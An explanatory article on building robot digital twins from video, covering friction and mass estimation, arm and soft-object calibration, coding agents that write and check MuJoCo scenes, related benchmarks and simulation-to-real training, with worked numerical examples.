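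Mass doesn't affect how quickly friction slows a sliding block, because the friction force is proportional to the mass, which cancels when the force is divided by it to get the deceleration. A block of lead and a block of balsa wood with the same friction coefficient and starting speed slide equally far, so video of them sliding would not reveal which was heavier.

The friction estimate depends on accurate measurements. At 30 frames a second, the whole slide takes about ten frames. If the software gets the stopping distance right but overestimates the initial speed by 5%, the friction estimate will be 10% too high. Fitting all the frames together is safer than relying on the first two. A scale error that makes the scene 5% too large also makes the speed and distance 5% too large, which raises the friction estimate by 5%. If the table slopes down by one degree in the direction of travel but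 the twin models it as level, the fit returns a coefficient of 0.30 when the true value is about 0.32.

The fitted value may still work in the simulation it came from, since the errors partly cancel. With a coefficient of 0.30, a block on the twin's level table stops in the right place. But if the robot pushes the block the other way, up the real slope, the twin predicts a slide of 17 centimetres, while the real block slides about 15.

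### What video leaves out

Objects at rest reveal even less than sliding ones. If a bag stays put on a board with a ten-degree slope, the coefficient of static friction is at least 0.18, the tangent of ten degrees, but it could just as well be 0.3 or 0.8.

Software can calculate the ratio of two objects' masses from how their speeds change when they collide, but it needs to know one mass to find the other. Similarly, a weight bouncing on a spring moves at a rate that depends on stiffness divided by mass. Doubling both leaves the motion unchanged, so software can fit only their ratio from video alone.

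Mass has little effect on the flight of a thrown bag, apart from drag. But the arm has to accelerate the bag before letting go, and a heavier bag slows the swing. If the bag weighs 450 grams instead of the expected 200, the robot will throw it short unless its motor controller compensates.

Finding an object's mass requires measuring a force. If a robot holds the bag still and a sensor in its wrist registers 4.4 newtons, the bag weighs 450 grams. Many robots have no such sensor but can estimate the force from the current in their motors, less accurately because friction in the gears also takes current. A robot can also find the mass by pushing the object. If a steady push of 3 newtons makes the block from the example speed up by one metre per second every second, its mass is about 760 grams, allowing for friction. For the bin, the robot can press the pedal slowly and record how the force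 rises with the distance. If there is only one bag, the easiest method is probably for a person to weigh it on a kitchen scale, which takes a few seconds.

World Labs acknowledges that shape, weight and friction may all be uncertain and that robots and cameras can differ from their specifications. It checks each reconstructed world by making the same movements in simulation and in reality and comparing what happens to the objects. The robot does not correct itself during these tests, because a robot that watches the object and adjusts its push could get the same result in both places even if the simulated friction were wrong.

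### What a model already knows about materials

A model like Argon can also draw physical values from its training, which includes a great deal of text about materials and products. It can recognise painted plywood and cotton cloth and suggest a plausible range for the friction between them. It may also supply the weight of a regulation cornhole bag, about 450 grams. For a standard product in good condition, such a value can be as good as a measurement.

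For friction, the estimated range is usually too wide to use directly. If the model estimates a coefficient between 0.25 and 0.5, a bag that starts up the ten-degree board at three metres per second would slide 109 centimetres at the low end and 69 at the high end, a difference of two and a half times the width of the hole. The range is more useful as a starting point for the fitting software's search. A coding agent can also use it to reject a fitted value of 3 as a sign that something else in the scene is wrong.

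Prior knowledge helps least when two objects look the same but behave differently. A soda can weighs about 13 grams when empty and around 370 when full, and a photograph of a closed can may not show whether it is full. Dust or damp can change how well a bag grips the board without changing how the board looks. A model has to measure these properties or train the robot to cope with the whole range of possible values.

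Models can also miss visible physical evidence. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of judgements that people make about a scene without thinking. One example is a photograph of horses pulling ploughs, in which the chains are taut because they carry the load. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. Elorian chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes. A model that made this mistake while building a twin would leave out the largest force in the scene.

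### Calibrating a robot arm

The robot itself also needs calibration, and here engineers have better data, because a robot can record its own commands and joint angles. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodieDreamer*, used such recordings to fit three values for a simulated arm. Friction and damping resist its motion, and stiffness sets how hard a joint pulls toward the angle that the controller asks for. Their module, PhysAligner, works in three steps:

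1. It takes real movements, picks 50 random sets of the three values, and simulates the movements with each set.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict how the simulated arm moves for any set of values.
3. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts the values, a little at a time, in whatever direction brings the predicted motion closer to the real motion.

The network is used because it is hard to work out from a physics engine which way to adjust a value. Contacts start and stop abruptly, so a slight change in friction may make no difference or a large one. The network is a smooth approximation of the engine, and software can calculate its slope directly. SimplerEnv, the older system that Wang and colleagues compared with PhysAligner, uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes and gradually becomes more selective about which ones to keep.

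Both systems calibrated an arm on 20 recordings from a public dataset.

| | SimplerEnv | PhysAligner |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation error | 0.1282 | 0.1101 |
| Translation error | 0.0963 | 0.1060 |
| Trajectory error (sum of the two) | 0.2245 | 0.2161 |
| Computing time | 12,888 s | 1,300 s |

PhysAligner is clearly faster, cutting the time from about three and a half hours to 22 minutes. The 3.74% reduction in "physical parameter estimation error" reported in the abstract is actually a reduction in trajectory error, which measures how the hand moved, not whether the fitted friction was closer to the true friction. Trajectory error also adds a distance to an angle, so the comparison depends on how the two are weighted. PhysAligner had a lower orientation error than SimplerEnv but a slightly higher position error. If the sum counted position twice, SimplerEnv would have the lower total error,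 at 0.3208 compared with 0.3221.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies in the resulting simulator. For a policy that used one camera, the average success rate on four real tasks rose from 42.5% to 77.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration, because the policy also had extra training by trial and error on simulated images that a video model had made to look real.

PhysAligner calibrates the robot arm but not the objects it handles. For cornhole, it would help simulate the arm's swing but not how the bag slides up the board. It also couldn't work from a video of a person in a garden, because it needs the commands that produced each movement.

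### Fitting soft objects

PhysTwin models objects that bend, such as a rope or a toy, as small masses joined by springs. Each spring pulls in proportion to how far it has stretched. A typical object has tens of thousands of springs, and each can have its own stiffness.

Jiang and colleagues used three depth cameras to film people lifting, stretching, pushing and squeezing the objects, in clips of one to ten seconds. Software tracked points on the object through each clip and converted them to 3D positions. The fitting had two stages. The first gave every spring the same stiffness and tried many combinations of that stiffness, the collision settings and the rule for which points to connect. The second started from the best combination and adjusted each spring separately, using a simulator that calculates how changing any spring would affect the motion.

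They fitted each twin to the first 70% of a clip and tested it on the rest. They also fitted some twins to one action and tested them on another, such as a one-handed lift followed by a two-handed stretch. The table gives the average distance between simulated points and points marked by hand, for PhysTwin and for GS-Dynamics, a neural network that learns an object's motion without explicit springs.

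| | Part used for fitting | Rest of the clip | Different action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysTwin | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| GS-Dynamics | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The paper's tables give no unit, but the figures are probably in metres. If so, PhysTwin was off by about nine millimetres on the motion it was fitted to and about two centimetres on new motion. An error of two centimetres is good for a stuffed animal, but it could make a gripper miss a thin rope.

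The springs have the same limitation as the bouncing weight. If every mass, stiffness and damping value doubled, the simulated toy would move exactly the same way when a hand moved it. A PhysTwin can therefore predict where a toy's leg will swing when a robot lifts the body, but it can't recover the toy's weight from the video. The weight won't noticeably affect a strong arm that moves to set positions, but it may determine whether a weak gripper can lift the toy.

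*MorphTwin* (2026) points out that a twin can reproduce the motion in a video and still respond wrongly to a new force. In a network of springs, the same springs control how an object changes shape and how it changes volume, so a simple network can't independently set how much the object narrows when stretched. A rubber band narrows a lot, for example, while a cork hardly does. MorphTwin gives each small region more ways to deform. In synthetic scenes, where the true values are known, it reduced the error in Poisson's ratio, which measures this narrowing, by 75.8% compared with PhysTwin, and the error in overall stiffness by 22.1%.

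On real objects, MorphTwin predicted later motion at most 14.4% more accurately than PhysTwin. The real and synthetic tests used different objects, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a twin can have quite wrong material values and still track the motion fairly well. These errors matter more when the robot does something the video didn't show. A video of someone throwing a beanbag would be a poor basis for simulating how the bag folds over the edge of the hole, because the throw doesn't bend it that way.

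## Writing and checking the simulation code

The positions, joints and friction values in a twin are written as text, as in the cornhole file, so a language model that can write software can also write a scene. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, inspects the result and revises the code. The agent often checks ordinary software against tests that a programmer wrote, but it checks a twin against the recording of the real scene.

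Running the code exposes mistakes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) that a wrong count in a program shows up in the rendered picture, while in a written description it looks just like a right one. The agent can then correct that number without changing the rest of the scene. It can also read values from the physics engine that no picture gives directly, such as the exact angle of a lid at every moment.

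### A lid with its hinge on the wrong edge

Suppose a coding agent receives a video, filmed from the side, of a person stepping on the pedal of a bin. The lid measures 30 centimetres from front to back and swings up around its back edge. The agent's first attempt at the lid might look like this, with x running from the front of the bin to the back:

```xml
<body name="lid" pos="0 0 0.60">
  <joint name="lid_hinge" type="hinge" pos="-0.15 0 0" axis="0 -1 0" range="0 75"/>
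  <geom type="box" size="0.15 0.12 0.005" mass="0.4"/>
</body>
```

The first number in the joint's position is negative, which puts the hinge on the front edge. Perhaps a strip of metal trim there looked like a hinge.

The agent runs the scene, presses the simulated pedal the way the foot presses the real one, and renders pictures from the camera's estimated position. The first picture matches the video because a closed lid looks the same wherever its hinge is. When the lid is open at 60 degrees, its raised edge is 26 centimetres above the rim and directly over the middle of the bin, whether the lid turns around its front edge or its back edge. An agent that compared only the highest point of the lid in that frame would miss the mistake.

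At 30 degrees, the raised edge is 11 centimetres in front of the middle in the video and 11 centimetres behind it in the simulation. The agent can also track the front edge, which rises 15 centimetres in the video but doesn't move in the simulation. It concludes that the hinge belongs at the back, changes -0.15 to 0.15 and runs the scene again.

Now the lid swings down into the bin. The axis that lifted the back edge lowers the front edge, so the agent also has to change "0 -1 0" to "0 1 0". In the third run, the lid follows the right path but opens in 0.2 seconds, while the real lid takes 0.4. The agent adds damping to the hinge and uses system identification to adjust the damping until the times match.

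If the agent had stopped after the first picture, the simulated lid would have stood between the robot and the opening, and a robot practising with soda cans would have learned to throw them over the lid.

The agent also needs a rule for when to stop. *DemoFoundry* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra rebuilds scenes from robot recordings. The system replays the robot's recorded controls and compares each object's outline in the simulation with its outline in the video. It measures the overlap by dividing the area both outlines share by the total area they cover. It keeps a scene if this ratio is at least 0.80 for every visible object in every view and frame it checks, and discards a scene that still fails after three rounds of repair.

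A threshold of 0.80 still lets some errors through. A rectangular bin 30 centimetres wide passes if it is up to 3.3 centimetres too far to one side. Errors in distance can be much larger. With only one camera, a flat target of the right size passes even if the simulation places it 12% too far away, which is about 70 centimetres for a target six metres from the camera. A second camera to the side would easily catch that error.

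Some checks don't require a recording. In *AgentGarten* (2026), the agent queries the engine for which objects touch and how much clearance they have, then repairs any object that has no support. This catches errors that someone looking at a picture may miss, such as a can floating two centimetres above a table.

### From a single pass to repeated revision

Language models wrote MuJoCo code for jointed objects before they routinely checked the results. *Real2Code* (Mandi, Weng et al., 2024) started from photographs of an object with its doors and drawers partly open. It separated the parts, filled in their hidden surfaces and fitted a tight box around each one. A language model then read the list of boxes and, for each moving part, chose one of the box's three directions as the joint axis. If the part turned on a hinge, the model also chose one of the box's four edges parallel to that axis.

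This replaced a numerical problem, which language models handled badly, with a multiple-choice question. Real2Code reconstructed objects with up to ten parts, while the methods Mandi and colleagues compared it with failed on objects with more than three. However, the pipeline ran in one direction, so if the language model chose the wrong edge for a lid, no later step opened the lid and compared it with a picture. The method was also hard to reuse. The Real2Code team had not released its language model, so researchers had to retrain it for a comparison in *Articulate-Anything* (2024).

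MirroS released Code-as-World in 2026. According to gmagazine, it describes a scene in a file, scene.json, that MuJoCo can run. One part lists the objects with their sizes, masses and friction. Another gives their initial state and the forces that act on them, and a third covers cameras, lighting and materials. Because the parts are separate, changing the lighting can't change the physics.

An agent proposes a scene, runs it, renders it and compares it with the video, for up to five rounds. If no version passes, the system rejects the scene. Each comparison gives the agent the differences in colour, depth, outline and path at selected frames. Outside tools do most of the visual analysis. SAM 3 outlines each object and tracks it across the picture, VGGT-Omega estimates depth and the camera's position, and SAM 3D generates the objects' shapes.

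MirroS compared this loop with the best of five independent attempts at the same scene. The loop did better on all four measures that gmagazine lists, including the overlap of objects and the error in their paths. Revision should help because the agent can keep the details it got right and redo only the wrong ones. Suppose a scene has ten details and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt gets all ten right 11% of the time, and the best of five attempts does so 43% of the time. With revision, the scene is fully correct after five rounds more than 99% of the time.

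That assumes the comparison reveals every mistake and that no repair causes a new one, so the real advantage will be smaller. The loop has no advantage for details that don't affect the picture, such as the stiffness of a hidden spring.

The headline scores published for Code-as-World measure how well models answer numerical questions about motion. MirroS trained models for this task on 988 scenes recovered from videos and 1,585 built from text. On 159 questions from a test called QuantiPhy, its nine-billion-parameter model scored 55.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 54.8, a gap too small to matter with so few questions. It is more informative that training on the scenes raised the MirroS model's score from 50.9 to 55.4. This suggests that the scenes contain useful physical information, but doesn't show that a robot could practise in them. Code-as-World also handles only rigid objects, so it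 couldn't simulate a beanbag folding into a hole.

### Replaying a recorded robot

*Agentic Real2Sim* (Chen, Xia et al., 2026) starts from richer data. It converts recordings from DROID, a public collection of robot manipulation data, into MuJoCo twins. Each recording includes the camera calibration, the robot's joint movements and video from which software can compute depth. When the simulated robot repeats those movements in the twin, it should get the same result as the real one.

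The language model makes only narrow decisions, such as which objects matter, which frame shows them clearly and whether an outline is good enough, while specialised tools take the measurements. Like Code-as-World, the system uses SAM 3 for outlines and SAM 3D for shapes. It also uses FoundationStereo for depth and FoundationPose to track each object's position and orientation. The language model also estimates materials and masses from the objects' appearance. Finally, the system tries small shifts in the position of the object the robot should pick up, and keeps one that produces a successful grasp.

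Chen and colleagues tested the system on 500 randomly selected recordings, using Gemma 4 31B, an open model. The system produced 242 successful replays (48.4%), 28 partial successes and 230 failures. In some failures the gripper nudged the object without lifting it. In others the system missed an important object, merged two objects into one shape, or got an object's size or starting position wrong. Clutter and poor light made these mistakes more likely.

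The scoring was fairly generous. Three other AI models compared frames from the replay with frames from the recording and scored the replay out of ten, and it passed if any one of them gave it at least eight. The judges could deduct no more than two points for a wrong action, so a replay whose only fault was a wrong action could still pass. Chen and colleagues report that, in the 349 episodes they could measure, the simulated objects were on average 107 millimetres from their recorded positions, more than the width of a soda can. That average includes failed replays, but it suggests that many twins reproduce the recorded events without placing the objects in exactly the right positions.

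The grasp adjustment makes the success rate harder to interpret. If the reconstruction places a cup two centimetres too far left, moving it may correct the mistake. But the shift could also compensate for a gripper that is slightly too narrow in the simulation, leaving the twin with two errors that cancel out. For *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026), other researchers ran the released system without this shift on 27 episodes, which took a median of 46 minutes each. *WorldMirror* (2026) describes a related system that aims to replay the recorded movements unchanged.

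A more capable language model did not improve the results. On the same 100 recordings, Gemma succeeded 48 times, Qwen 3.6 35B 45 times, GPT-5.4 43 times and Claude Haiku 4.5 37 times. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors come from the perception tools and the simulation. That seems plausible for a system in which the language model does so little, but the choice of model could still matter if the model had to do the whole task.

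They also tested Gemma on the whole job. It had a general coding tool and up to an hour for each of three recordings that the full system had converted, but none of the prepared steps. It did not produce a working twin for any of them. Problems included scene files that MuJoCo couldn't read and objects that never moved. Three attempts with a relatively small model are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

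### Larger models without a prepared pipeline

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests nine coding agents on a harder version of that job. Its benchmark, Video2World, has 222 tasks based on 189 clips of robots and people handling objects. An agent gets an ordinary colour video, with no depth data, camera calibration or task description. It has three hours to build the scene in a given simulator and write commands that make a given robot repeat what happens in the clip. It can run and revise its work any number of times within the three hours, but it can submit only once.

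The evaluator then runs the submission. Once the simulation starts, objects may move only through simulated physics, so an agent can't animate a cup along the right path. The evaluator checks whether the scene runs, how closely the shapes and movements match hidden measurements, and whether the robot completes the task. The table shows four of these measures. Progress is the average score for partial completion, from 0 to 1.

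| System | Scene runs | Task success | Progress | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-assisted reference | 100% | 58.8% | 0.70 | 0.15 cm |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.1% | 25.5% | 0.53 | 1.00 cm |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.8% | 16.0% | 0.34 | 1.14 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 10.7% | 0.33 | 0.69 cm |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 4.8% | 0.21 | 1.41 cm |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 92.4% | 4.1% | 0.13 | 1.50 cm |
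| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 2.5% | 0.11 | 1.37 cm |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.09 | 1.25 cm |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 2.0% | 0.09 | 1.62 cm |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 87.6% | 1.5% | 0.11 | 1.51 cm |

Almost every scene runs, but the median agent completes only 4.1% of the tasks. Fable 5.1, the best of the nine, completes only about a quarter, though it often gets partway, for example by picking up an object. Tang and colleagues did not test Argon, which Google released a day after the date on their paper. The only Google model in the table is Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its 2.0% success rate is a poor guide to Argon's, because Argon is newer and larger and success rates have risen quickly between model generations.

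The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of controlling the robot. An agent may build an accurate table and cup and then fail because it plans a bad grasp. It also has to submit its commands in advance, and its trial runs differ somewhat from the final evaluation, so a grasp that worked in a trial run can fail in the evaluation. Even with manual corrections and extra information about the source scene, the human-assisted version failed about 41% of the time. The success rates probably understate how useful these agents would be to someone who already has a good policy and needs only the scene.

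The set-up also differed among the nine models. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 ran in the coding tools Codex CLI and Claude Code. The other seven ran in OpenCode with one processor and four gigabytes of memory, so the ranking reflects the tools as well as the models.

GPT-6 Astra's shapes were more accurate than Fable 5.1's, but Fable completed more than twice as many tasks. When Tang and colleagues compared scenes built by the same model for the same kind of task, smaller geometric errors usually went with more success. But accurate shapes were not enough, and an agent could sometimes make up for an inaccurate layout by planning the robot's movements around it.

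The success measure has a weakness for anyone who wants a digital twin, because each agent's robot works in the scene that agent built. If the agent gave the cup too much friction, the task would become easier. The error wouldn't show up in the geometry scores, and the path of the cup might look right too. A real robot trained in that scene could learn a grasp too weak to hold the real cup.

### A common way to run the tests

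Several other benchmarks measure parts of the same ability, but they require different outputs. Physics-IQ provides the first three seconds of a video and scores predictions of the next five. PhysCodeGym requires a scene in the animation program Blender. A researcher who wants to test one agent on both has to connect it to each separately.

*Real2SimLab* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) presents a platform that connects 47 coding agents and five other methods to six benchmarks, including Video2World. Tasks and programs share a format, so each method and each benchmark connects only once, which takes at most 58 adapters instead of the 312 needed to connect every pair separately. Zhang and colleagues have not published scores for the 52 methods and leave a systematic comparison to future work. Most of the 47 agents are tools such as Aider and OpenHands, which can run different language models, so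 the count doesn't mean that the platform covers 47 models. The agents include Gemini CLI, which should make Argon fairly easy to test.

For most benchmarks, Real2SimLab copies the finished program, runs the copy offline without access to the hidden answers, and scores the result. This prevents a lucky run during development from counting as the program's normal behaviour. The platform can also run the copy twice with the same random seed to check that the results match.

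Where a benchmark has no suitable scorer of its own, Zhang and colleagues use a measure called reproduction skill:

skill = 1 − (error of the simulation ÷ error of a scene where nothing moves)

If a simulated object is on average 5 centimetres from its recorded position, and an object that never moved would have been 20 centimetres away, the skill is 0.75. A skill of 1 means the simulation matches the recorded positions exactly, and a negative skill means that leaving everything still would have been more accurate.

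When several recordings of the same event exist, the platform also scores one real recording against another. Suppose two beanbag throws differ by 10 centimetres on average, and a bag that never left the hand would be off by two metres. Scored against the first throw, the second then has a skill of 0.95. A simulation that scores 0.99 has reproduced details specific to one throw, and the extra accuracy won't help a robot with other throws.

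### When the video matches and the physics doesn't

The main objection to all of these loops is that they check a scene only against recorded actions, and a robot will try others. For the pedal bin, an agent could write a script that opens the lid 1.2 seconds after the start, whether or not anything touches the pedal. Every frame would match the video, but a robot practising with this bin would learn that it can skip the pedal. Code-as-World includes an engine for this kind of animation, which moves objects through set positions without calculating forces, alongside its physics engine.

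Video2World's ban on animating objects rules out this kind of scene, but a scene that uses proper physics can still be wrong. Suppose the real pedal has a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and the agent guesses 500. Pressing the pedal down five centimetres then takes 100 newtons on the real bin and 25 in the simulation. A person's foot pushes either pedal all the way down, so the real and simulated videos look the same. But a robot that learned in the simulation to press with 25 newtons will move the real pedal only 1.25 centimetres, and the lid will barely open. Pressing harder also changes how the robot balances. Spot weighs about 33 kilograms, so 100 newtons is nearly a third of its weight.

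Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Agentic Real2Sim doesn't directly test its estimates of mass and friction, because a single recording shows too little of how each object responds.

One response is to test the simulation on actions that were held back when building it, as Jiang and colleagues did with PhysTwin. For the bin, an agent could build the scene from a full press of the pedal and test it on a half press. The scripted lid would fail because it would open fully, but the lid with the wrong spring would pass, because the pedal's position sets the lid's angle whatever force the foot applies. A recording of the foot slipping off the pedal would be more useful, since a stiffer spring pushes the pedal back faster. Even that recording would give only the ratio of stiffness to mass.

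A held-out test is more informative when its actions differ more from those used to fit the simulation. Physics-IQ's last five seconds are a fair test of prediction, but they usually continue an event that has already begun. A robot can choose more informative actions, such as pressing the pedal slowly to measure its spring. In *VisualPatchWorld*, the system makes short probing movements to choose the general form of the rules of motion, then fits their parameters to a record of actions and results.

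Another response is to test whether the scene makes physical sense. *3DCodeVerse* (2026) describes a microwave oven that GPT-6 Astra wrote as code. Automatic checks swept its door through a range of angles and verified that points on the same rigid part stayed the same distance apart. Checks like these catch a door that comes off its hinge or stretches as it opens. But they can only show that an object is possible, not that it matches the one in the video, so they would miss the bin lid hinged on its front edge and the weak spring. A lid can turn around either edge, and some bins have weak springs.

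Tests can go further by checking whether the simulated object works. *Lab2Sim* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds laboratory equipment from videos of people and robots using it. The paper scores whether the equipment works in simulation separately from how it looks, and the system includes an independent check and repair step. For the bin, such a test would check that the lid opens when the pedal is pressed and closes when the pedal is released. The scripted lid would fail again, but a lid with the wrong spring could pass.

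The strongest evidence comes from running the same policy on a real robot and in simulation. Chen and colleagues trained a policy only on real demonstrations, then measured its success rate on six real pick-and-place tasks and on their simulated twins. Tasks that were harder in reality were generally harder in simulation too, with a correlation of 0.92 between the success rates. Because the policy chose its own movements, this tested the twins on actions beyond the original recordings.

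With only six tasks, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't require equal success rates. If the success rate on every task were exactly 20 percentage points higher in the twins, the correlation would still be perfect. The rates in the experiment did differ on some tasks, so the twins seem better suited to choosing between tasks or policies than to predicting how often a robot will succeed.

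World Labs' check, which compares the same movements in simulation and reality, would be quick for the bin. Spot could press the real pedal and the simulated one 20 times each. If the lid opened every time in simulation but only five times in reality, the agent would know that something was wrong with the simulated pedal, even if the simulation matched every frame of the original video.

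## Training in the simulation and moving to the real robot

A finished twin has four main uses. Engineers can use it to search for one good movement, train a policy by trial and error, produce demonstrations for a neural network to imitate, or find out which of several policies will do best. The simulation errors that are acceptable differ for each use.

### Four uses of a twin

A search suits a task that a few numbers can describe. A throw depends mainly on the speed of the hand, the angle of release and the direction. With ten values for each, software can simulate all 1,000 combinations and keep the throw that lands nearest the hole. The robot then repeats this fixed motion without reacting to anything while its arm is moving.

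Reinforcement learning uses trial and error, guided by a score called the reward, to train a policy that can react during the task. A ten-second task with 20 actions a second involves 200 decisions, too many for software to try every combination.

To produce demonstrations, a person teleoperates the simulated robot through a task a few times. Software turns those recordings into hundreds of variants, and a VLA learns to imitate the successful ones. A program or another policy can also supply the original recordings.

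To compare policies, engineers run several already trained ones in the twin and take the best to the real robot. They can still pick the best policy if every cup in the twin is slightly too slippery, as long as the error lowers every policy's score by a similar amount. The same error is more serious in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm learns whatever movements score well, including ones that work only because of the error.

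In Google's cornhole demonstration, Argon appears to have searched for one movement. It adjusted the posture and swing in simulation, and neither news report mentions a neural network trained to throw. Spot's practice with the pedal bin also seems to have been a search, or just a rehearsal of movements in its prepared skill. The tabletop experiment's 4,500 simulated episodes served as demonstrations for training, probably of a VLA. None of the three clearly involves reinforcement learning or a comparison of policies.

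### Learning by trial and error

Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy with a rule of this form:

change in θ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the list of numbers that define the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than usual, and α sets the size of the change. If A is negative, the rule makes the action less likely.

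For example, a policy might throw bags at about 6.0 metres per second and 45 degrees toward a target four metres away. One bag leaves at 5.9 metres per second and lands 45 centimetres short. Another leaves at 6.1 and lands 21 centimetres short. The average miss is 33 centimetres, so the faster throw has a positive advantage and the slower one a negative advantage. The update shifts the policy toward faster throws.

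RialTo, a system from 2024, needed a lot of human help to set up this kind of training. According to The Robot Report, the user scanned a room with a phone app, then added joints in an editing program. The user also had to demonstrate the task, and reinforcement learning started from those demonstrations. Training a policy took up to three days of computing time, according to MIT's *Precision home robots learn with real-to-sim-to-real*.

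*X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for robot demonstrations. Its software tracks an object in a depth-camera video of a person moving it. The simulated robot then earns more reward the closer it brings the object to the next position and orientation in the video. The robot doesn't have to copy the person's hand, so it can find a grasp or a push that suits its own gripper. For cornhole, Argon did copy the person's arm movement, which makes sense because the swing determines where the bag goes.

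The policy trained on this reward with reinforcement learning receives the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't have. For X-Sim, Dan and colleagues therefore ran this policy in simulation from many starting positions, with varied lighting and camera angles, and kept the successful runs as demonstrations. They then trained a second policy to produce the same movements from camera images alone.

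X-Sim tested the result on a real robot arm, with ten trials on each of five tasks: placing a mustard bottle, putting corn in a basket, putting a shoe on a rack, inserting a mug and turning a letter into place without grasping it. On average, X-Sim made 30% more progress than the methods it was compared with. Progress includes partial credit, so a robot that always reached and grasped the object but never finished the task would score 67%. On the letter task, X-Sim scored 83.3%, while a method that tracked the object's exact position during the task scored 43.3%.

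Dan and colleagues report that on a harder version of the bottle task, with more varied starting positions, X-Sim succeeded in nine of ten trials after one minute of human video, while a policy trained on ten minutes of teleoperation succeeded in seven of ten. This difference is too small to show that X-Sim was better, but the results suggest that it did about as well with a tenth of the recording time. That time doesn't include scanning the objects and the room, which X-Sim also required.

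### Multiplying demonstrations

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) used teleoperation inside the simulation. The system rebuilds a scene from phone video in about five minutes per object. For the robot experiments, an operator spent a few minutes correcting each scene, and a person then steered the simulated robot through each task 10 to 15 times. The program MimicGen cut these recordings into parts, such as reaching for a cup or lifting it, and recombined them for new object positions. In one set of tests, each policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations.

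SimFoundry can also replace the reconstructed objects with digital cousins, such as a mug with a different handle. The table shows policies trained on the twin and nine cousins, with no real demonstrations of the task.

| Robot and task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms: put a pot on a stove | 100% | 99% |
| Two arms: stack dishes | 92% | 43% |
| Two arms: throw away trash | 97% | 28% |
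| One arm: stack dishes | 88% | 96% |
| One arm: put a marker in a drawer | 60% | 20% |
| One arm: throw away trash | 48% | 20% |

The average success rate falls from 81% in simulation to 51% in reality, but the drop varies a lot between tasks. In the trash task, a robot must open a bin, put a cup inside and close the bin. When the two-armed robot practised only in the twin, without cousins, it succeeded 97% of the time in simulation but never in reality.

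Ranawaka and colleagues used 25 trials for each result, so if they measured a success rate of 20%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. A rate of 99% can't come from 25 pass-or-fail trials, so some of the two-armed results probably pool several runs or include partial credit.

The one-armed policies started from π0.5, a VLA already trained on real recordings from the same kind of robot. Before training in simulation, π0.5 stacked the dishes 48% of the time and never completed the other two tasks. The simulated training doubled its success rate at stacking dishes but helped much less with the other two tasks.

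Ranawaka and colleagues also trained one policy on 13 simulated tasks. Its success rate on the real robot rose from 28% to 46% on those tasks but stayed at 26% on seven others. According to the project page, a version of π0.5 without the robot-specific training improved from 0% to 29% on the seven other tasks. In simulation, that version probably learned general control of the arm, which the first policy already had.

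### How accurate a throw has to be

The beanbag's flight shows how a small error in a simulation can cause a complete failure that is nevertheless easy to correct. If the bag lands at the height from which the robot released it, and drag is negligible, the distance it travels is:

range = v² sin(2θ) / g

Here v is the speed at release, θ is the angle above horizontal and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A four-metre throw at 45 degrees needs a speed of 6.26 metres per second. Google didn't publish the real distance, so four metres is an assumption.

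The distance a bag travels depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% error in speed moves the landing point by about 2%, or eight centimetres. The hole is about 15 centimetres wide, so a bag aimed at the middle can land at most 7.5 centimetres off with its centre still over the opening. A bag that lands a little short can still slide in, but a direct hit requires the speed to be right to within about 1%.

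The release angle matters much less. At 45 degrees, sin(2θ) is at its maximum, so small changes in angle hardly affect the distance. A bag released at 46 degrees lands only 2.4 millimetres short, and one released at 48 degrees lands 2.2 centimetres short. In a flatter throw at 30 degrees, a one-degree error would move the landing point by about eight centimetres. Aim to the left or right always matters, since one degree of error moves the bag seven centimetres sideways at this distance.

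A simulated motor can easily differ from the real one by more than 1%, so some correction on the real robot was almost inevitable. If the real arm is 5% slower than the simulated one, the first bag lands 39 centimetres short. Measuring that one miss is enough to work out most of the correction, since raising the commanded speed by 5% leaves the next bag only two centimetres short.

Argon shifted the release point by a few centimetres, which can have the same effect. If the hand speeds up steadily over one metre before letting go, the square of its speed is proportional to the distance it has covered, so releasing the bag two centimetres later adds 2% to the range, or about eight centimetres.

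Such corrections remove a consistent error but not the variation from one throw to the next. If the landing points have a standard deviation of four centimetres, averaging four throws gives the consistent error to within about two centimetres. After a perfect correction, the robot would get the length right about 94% of the time. But if the hand's speed has a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation of the landing points is eight centimetres, and the robot would get the length right only about 65% of the time even after a perfect correction. Improving that would take a more repeatable arm or a shorter throw.

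Errors are harder to correct when the robot stays in contact with an object. For example, if a robot pushes a block across a table with one fingertip slightly off centre, the block turns, which moves the fingertip further off centre and makes the block turn faster. If the offset grows by 20% for every centimetre of pushing, an offset of 1 mm becomes about 6 mm after 10 cm and 38 mm after 20 cm, enough for the finger to slip off a small block.

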